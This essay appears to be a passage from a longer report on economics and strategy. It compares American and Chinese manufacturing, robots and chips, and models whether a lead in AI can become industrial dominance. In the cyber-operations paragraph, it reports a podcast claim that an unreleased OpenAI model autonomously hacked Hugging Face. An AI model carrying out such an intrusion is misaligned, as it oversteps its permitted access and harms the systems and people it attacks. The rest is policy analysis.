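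The results so far are modest. TSMC's Arizona plant now makes advanced chips, and American steel output rose by about 3 per cent in 2025, but factories employed slightly fewer people at the end of that year than at the start.

The rise in robot installations is weak evidence of reshoring. Installations rose by about 3,800 between 2024 and 2025, based on IFR's preliminary count for 2025. Food companies accounted for roughly 700 of the increase, and carmakers bought slightly fewer robots than before. IFR attributes the recovery to the food industry and to businesses outside manufacturing, such as warehouses, neither of which had moved to China. It expects reshoring to raise demand in future. That could well happen, since a company that announced a plant in 2025 may not buy robots for it until 2027 or later.

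Shipbuilding shows how hard it is to revive an industry that has almost disappeared. The South Korean company Hanwha bought a shipyard in Philadelphia in 2024, and South Korea later promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding. In October 2025 the United States began charging port fees on Chinese-built ships, but in November it suspended them for a year as part of a truce with China. By the end of 2025, none of this had noticeably changed countries' shares of world shipbuilding.

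### What American factories do better

American manufacturing is strongest in products that few other countries can make. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, while COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, delivered about 15 of its C919, which competes with Boeing's 737. The C919 uses engines from a joint venture of the American company GE Aerospace and France's Safran. When the United States stopped engine exports to COMAC for several weeks in 2025, China had no engine of its own ready to replace them.

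Three of the five largest suppliers of chip-making equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American, and the other two are Dutch and Japanese. Chinese firms are replacing some of this equipment, but they are furthest behind in equipment for the most precise steps. American companies also sell much of the software that engineers everywhere use to design chips, aircraft and machines. But software is easier to copy than a jet engine, and AI workers that write good code could help China develop its own.

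An American factory worker produces about $225,000 of value added a year and a Chinese one about $45,000. Part of this gap reflects profits on patented medicines and well-known brands, and lower prices for many goods in China, rather than more physical output per worker. American workers also have more equipment per person, and fewer of them do work that a cheap machine could do. Output per hour in American manufacturing has barely grown since 2019, so the lead is not getting larger.

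### Japan, Germany and South Korea

If the United States can count on its allies, the comparison should include their robots too. At the end of 2024 Japan had 450,500 robots in use, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*. The shares of the world total in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) imply about 392,000 in South Korea and 280,000 in Germany.

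| | Robots in use, end of 2024 | Robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 393,700 | 38,500 |
| Japan | 450,500 | 36,200 |
| South Korea | about 392,000 | 30,000 |
| Germany | about 280,000 | just under 25,000 |
| All four | about 1,520,000 | about 130,000 |
| China | 2,027,000 | 354,000 |

Together, the four allies had three quarters as many robots as China, but in 2025 they installed a little over a third as many. Their combined manufacturing value added, around $5 trillion, is slightly larger than China's. South Korea and Japan build most of the merchant ships that China doesn't, and Japan and Germany are among the leading makers of robots and precise machine tools.

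The United States and its allies do not act as a single economy. A Japanese robot maker will expand for American customers only if it expects them to keep buying, and tariffs on its robots would make that less likely. Germany and Japan also sell a lot to China and would lose by choosing sides. Their factories might be as valuable to the United States as its own in a war or a long trade dispute, but in ordinary times they mostly supply any paying customer, including Chinese carmakers that buy their robots.

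### Overcapacity and thin margins

China can make more of many goods than its people buy. It exported about 119 million tonnes of steel in 2025, more than the United States produced. Factory-gate prices fell for more than three years from October 2022, and China's carmakers made profits of only about 4 per cent of revenue in 2025. Officials now campaign against "involution", their word for competition so fierce that nobody gains from it. In late 2025 the government's planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, when more than 150 companies were making similar machines.

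Low margins leave companies less money for research, and local governments may keep weak firms alive to protect jobs. The IMF paper estimates that China's industrial policy has lowered productivity across the economy by about 1.2 per cent by steering money to the wrong firms. This loss is small compared with how much Chinese industry has grown.

Official figures put China's industrial utilisation at about 75 per cent in 2025, close to the American rate for manufacturing, although the two countries measure it differently. China's spare capacity is concentrated in industries such as cars, solar panels and steel. An unused car plant loses money for its owner, but a government that suddenly wanted robots or drones could start making them there much sooner than it could build a new plant. China's dependence on foreign customers is a more serious weakness. Its goods exports exceeded its imports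 by nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025, and other countries could respond with tariffs that leave many Chinese factories without enough buyers.

### Value, volume and precision

Suppose an American firm makes 1,000 pumps a year for chemical plants, sells them for $20,000 each and spends $8,000 per pump on materials and services. Its value added is $12 million. A Chinese firm makes 60,000 garden pumps a year, sells them for $300 each and spends $200 per pump, so its value added is $6 million. The American firm is twice as large by value added, but the Chinese firm makes 60 times as many pumps. If the chemical pump also needs a seal that only two companies in the world can produce, neither value added nor the number of pumps shows whether one country could stop the other's production.

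Value added is the best of the three measures for comparing what manufacturing earns, but it is a poor guide to how many machines a country could build quickly, because it includes drugs, petrol and processed food. It also depends on exchange rates. If the yuan rose 10 per cent against the dollar, Chinese manufacturing would be 10 per cent larger in dollars even if physical output did not change.

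Physical volume is more relevant than monetary value to expanding quickly, since a new power plant needs the same amount of steel whatever its price. But tonnage doesn't measure quality, and the steel in a robot's gears has to be cleaner and more uniform than the steel in a concrete wall's reinforcing bars. A country can be very good at making one kind and still import the other.

High-precision output is small in both tonnes and dollars, but other production can be impossible without it. This is why China can make a third of the world's machine tools by value and still depend on foreign suppliers for some of the most accurate ones. Similarly, the United States leads in jet engines but depends on China for magnets.

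These measures can move in opposite directions. In 2025 China's steel output fell by about 4 per cent, while its manufacturing value added grew by about 6 per cent after inflation, according to official figures. Builders were using less steel, and factories were making more cars, electronics and robots.

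## What an AI workforce is worth to a country with few factories

The United States has far more AI chips than China but far fewer factories. The elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical input, σ, largely determines which country would gain more from another million digital workers.

### An example with two countries

Suppose country A has ten units of cognitive input and one of physical input, while country B has two units of cognitive input and three of physical input. The table applies the production function from earlier, with a = 1/3, so an economy with one unit of each input would produce 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure the United States or China.

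| | A, σ = 0.5 | B, σ = 0.5 | A, σ = 2 | B, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.43 | 2.57 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Change with twice the cognitive input | +2% | +27% | +57% | +25% |
| Change with half the cognitive input | −5% | −30% | −33% | −16% |
| Change with twice the physical input | +91% | +40% | +35% | +67% |

At σ = 0.5, A gains very little from more digital workers because it already has more thinking than its machines can use, while B gains more than ten times as much. At σ = 2, A gains more than twice as much as B.

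At the lower elasticity, A can't overtake B by adding digital workers. Even an unlimited number would raise its output only to 1.5, while B would still produce 1.8 after losing half its cognitive input. To match B, A would have to nearly double its machines and manual workers.

This affects the claim that denying chips to an industrial power limits its output. Suppose half of B's cognitive input comes from office workers and half from AI. Losing all its AI would reduce B's output by 30 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 16 per cent at σ = 2. Chip controls hurt an industrial power most when machines are hard to replace, which is also when extra chips are least useful to the country withholding them. But B keeps its factories and can build more, so its output could still approach 6, more than double its present level, even with its cognitive input stuck at 2. The controls would slow B's growth without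 removing its industrial lead.

### Products that need few machines

A single elasticity for a whole economy averages over large differences between products. Software and pure mathematics need hardly any machines outside the data centre, so A could produce about five times as much of them as B. Much AI research also needs few other machines, which helps a country with many chips stay ahead in developing AI models.

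Cyber operations also need little besides computers. On the Faster, Please! podcast, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute says an unreleased OpenAI model autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. A country with many AI workers capable of this could try to shut down a rival's ports or power plants. This would reduce the rival's physical output without increasing the attacker's, and the rival might retaliate.

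Ships, steel and artillery shells are at the other extreme, and a lot of engineering research lies in between. A country that leads in AI could have the best drone designs in the world and still have fewer drones than its rival.

### Turning digital workers into factories

One view is that a country with a lead in AI can use it to build factories before its rival catches up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively defends a version of this view. He expects growth to speed up as an automated economy gets larger. In his simplest model, output after t years is

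Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. If one country starts three times as large as another and they don't trade, the smaller one grows by only 43 per cent in the time it takes the larger to grow tenfold. The larger economy is then 21 times the size of the smaller.

In the model, the economy that starts out larger has the advantage, but which economy is larger depends on the measure. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, while China has more factories. Davidson thinks America's lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. But Britain's growth came from mills, mines and railways on its own soil, so the precedent applies to a country with factories at least as well as to one with chips.

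According to Binder, in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. This assumes the two countries start out equal. If the rival starts out three times as large, the same head start leaves the leader only a third ahead.

The time needed to close a gap is

log₂(gap) ÷ (leader's doublings a year − rival's doublings a year).

The table shows how many years a country that doubles its output every year would take to close each gap. All the gaps except the gap of 3 are China's actual leads over the United States in manufacturing value added, robots in use and steel.

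| Rival's lead at the start | Rival doesn't grow | Rival doubles every 10 years | Rival doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5.1 times | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 12 times | 3.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

If the rival also doubles every year, the gap never closes. These years start only after the initial lag, while the leader builds enough capital-goods plants to grow this fast. Binder estimates that tripling electricity output would take a little over five years from the start.

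Money from AI could also pay for ordinary factories. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The same sum spent on factories would add about 12 per cent a year to US manufacturing's $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, America would need about five years to match China's manufacturing value added, assuming that China's doesn't grow, no capital wears out and there are enough workers for the new factories.

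Davidson also asks whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it owned $1 trillion of physical capital and everyone else owned $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month to get ahead within nine months. At one doubling a year it would need almost nine years, and its competitors would probably have caught up in AI long before then.

### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

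A country that comes second in AI could still end up with the larger automated industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in expanding industry, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry.

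A high rate of investment may be an advantage. China invests about 40 per cent of its output, and the United States about 20 per cent. In Binder's model with half-year delays, saving 50 per cent of output instead of 30 makes the first doubling come a year earlier. China's larger power-equipment industry would also help, and its government can order state banks and companies to expand together.

This view also requires good AI to reach the second country fairly soon. That country could develop its own, copy published methods or steal a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, told 80,000 Hours that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the trained weights of a leading American model. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, but at σ = 0.5 an industrial country's first digital workers add a lot to its output.

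In *Why China thinks it will lead the next industrial revolution*, Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China says the country now believes it can do so. Its approach to AI fits that ambition. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than aim for AGI. This approach should give Chinese firms experience with AI in factories, but it would be a serious mistake if robots turn out to need AGI and the United States keeps it to itself.

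The podcast also covers why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from economies having recently doubled about every 30 years, so that each doubling came with about 30 years of new technology. A country that doubles its output by copying existing factories gets more weapons, but not necessarily better ones, so a smaller country with much better AI might stay ahead militarily for some time.

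### How long the lead in AI would have to last

If America and China would each double their output every year after a period of preparation, a country a third of its rival's size would have to finish preparing at least 1.6 years earlier to match its rival's output. If preparation took America four and a half years and China three and a half, America would need sufficiently capable AI 2.6 years before China. The one-year difference is a guess, but China seems likely to prepare faster because it has a larger industrial base.

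The present lead in models looks much shorter than that. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts China at parity in models with the G7 countries and their partners. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, disagrees, saying in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that China is "trailing substantially". He gives no measure in the clip, and he has political reasons to make the claim.

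The lead in computing power is larger. David Feith, a former White House official, said in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 per cent as much. These production figures overstate the gap in chips in use, which RAND put at about ten to one, because they cover only one year and leave out China's other chip makers and its stock of foreign chips.

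A lead in chips can be roughly converted into a lead in time. By Forethought's estimates, chips and algorithms together improve by at least one and a half doublings a year, with algorithms contributing at least one. With unchanged spending, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then need about 2.2 years to run as many digital workers as the leader runs today. If export controls stopped its chips from improving, it would need 3.3 years. Adding seven months for the lag in models gives a lead of about three to four years, which is longer than the 2.6 years required.

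But an industrial country can start building automated factories before it matches the leader's workforce, as long as it has good enough models and enough chips to run them in its factories. If a modest number of digital workers is enough, the relevant lead is closer to seven months, which is too short. So the answer again depends on σ, and on how much computing power the robots need.

A country's lead in AI models could also grow once AI does most AI research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would then become rarer because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a large enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Those are big assumptions for a country that imports its machine tools and magnets.

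*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulated two competing blocs, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In the model, income pays for hardware, hardware lets a bloc use more AI, and using AI improves the AI. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. A longer head start hardly changed how often this happened, and mainly widened the gap. After 20 years, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start, and in 58 to 62 per cent with a 24-month one.

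These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In 96 per cent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology helped that lead grow. Sytsma drew the parameter that controls this effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of all runs had it by assumption. In the model, there is also only one kind of product and AGI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes most of the difficulty that a country with few factories would face.

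### Chip controls and industrial capacity

Analysts of chip controls often use "industrial capacity" to mean the capacity to make chips and power data centres. Fedasiuk describes AI as a competition between industrial systems, but his *Voltcraft* report estimates how much computing power companies will have and where. He rightly argues that running AI at scale takes "tons of devices that turn electricity into tokens", but his argument leaves out factories.

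Goujon and colleagues compare eight layers of technology. The G7 and its partners dominate chips, cloud computing and digital services, and have a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. A policy that considers only chips would miss China's advantages in the layers closest to physical production.

Chip controls could still limit a very large expansion of robots. On Binder's assumptions, a server with eight AI chips can run about 31 robots working around the clock. If the chips are comparable to B300s, Huawei's estimated 2026 output could run between 240,000 and 620,000 robots. That is more than enough for the 100,000 humanoids China expects to make in 2026, but far too little for 10 million a year. These numbers are as uncertain as Binder's estimate of the human brain's computing power, and a robot that only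 fits bearings needs much less computing power than a brain. The controls would probably matter little to Chinese factories in the next year or two, but could matter a great deal in a robot boom around 2030 if Chinese chip production hasn't grown by then.

A follower can also use denial against the leader. Sytsma tested this by having the follower restrict the leader's computing, supply chains and construction once the leader's income was five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold in 68 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. A country behind in chips can still impose such restrictions, as China does by requiring licences for magnet exports. Restrictions would work best early, while the leader still needed imported parts for its first automated factories.

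### Renting factories abroad

A country short of machines can also use other countries' machines, as American AI companies already do. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, report that American firms design most AI chips, but mostly Asian firms manufacture them. Companies in Asia, Mexico and elsewhere assemble many of the servers. In the first quarter of 2025, US investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104 per cent, but it added less to GDP than this suggests because much of the hardware was imported. Many of the chips in IFP's American total presumably come from Taiwan.

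Suppose that in the two-country example A, which has ten units of cognitive input and one of physical input, has an ally with two of each. At σ = 0.5 they produce 1.43 and 2 separately, or 3.43 in total. If they pool their inputs through trade, they produce 4, well above B's 2.57. If each unit of input is paid what the last unit of its kind adds to output, the ally gets 78 per cent of the gain, because it owns two of the three units of physical input, which is the scarce one.

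Davidson describes how American AI might instruct workers in Germany on how to use German factories to make better products, including robots. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the business, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. Either way, the manufacturing would happen in Germany, and the robots would build more robots there. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

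American policy already encourages part of this. In July 2025 the Trump administration started a programme to export American AI technology. According to IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, it is meant to bring partners into an American-led system. The United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together have about as much industry as China, and Davidson notes that America and its allies have more than half of world GDP. He thinks such a bloc could outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls, but only if it stopped its technology from spreading.

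That would be difficult, because the incentive to sell to the other side is very large. At σ = 0.5, a unit of cognitive work is worth 1.1 units of physical input in B but 0.005 in A, a 225-fold difference. If A and B pooled their inputs, A would earn 20 per cent more and B 33 per cent more. A government that cares about its own people's income would allow the trade, while one that worries mainly about its rival's relative strength would forbid it. Companies under such a ban would have good reason to evade it.

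Rented factories are also less secure than a country's own. The host can tax them, restrict their exports or stop the work in a crisis. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that investments in AI infrastructure abroad can become dependencies that are very costly or impossible to reverse. The same applies to factories, which are harder to replace than a contract for computing power. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept this because fast growth would soon make up the loss. But at one doubling a year, recovery would take about 1.6 years, as long as it takes to close a threefold gap with a rival.

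The risk for the allies is that the arrangement won't last. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that, if predictions of very powerful AI are right, countries without their own frontier models could lose nearly all their economic and political leverage. The ally in the example has plenty of leverage while machines are scarce, but it would lose most of that leverage if A used the rented factories to make machine tools and robots, shipped them home and no longer needed the ally's machines.
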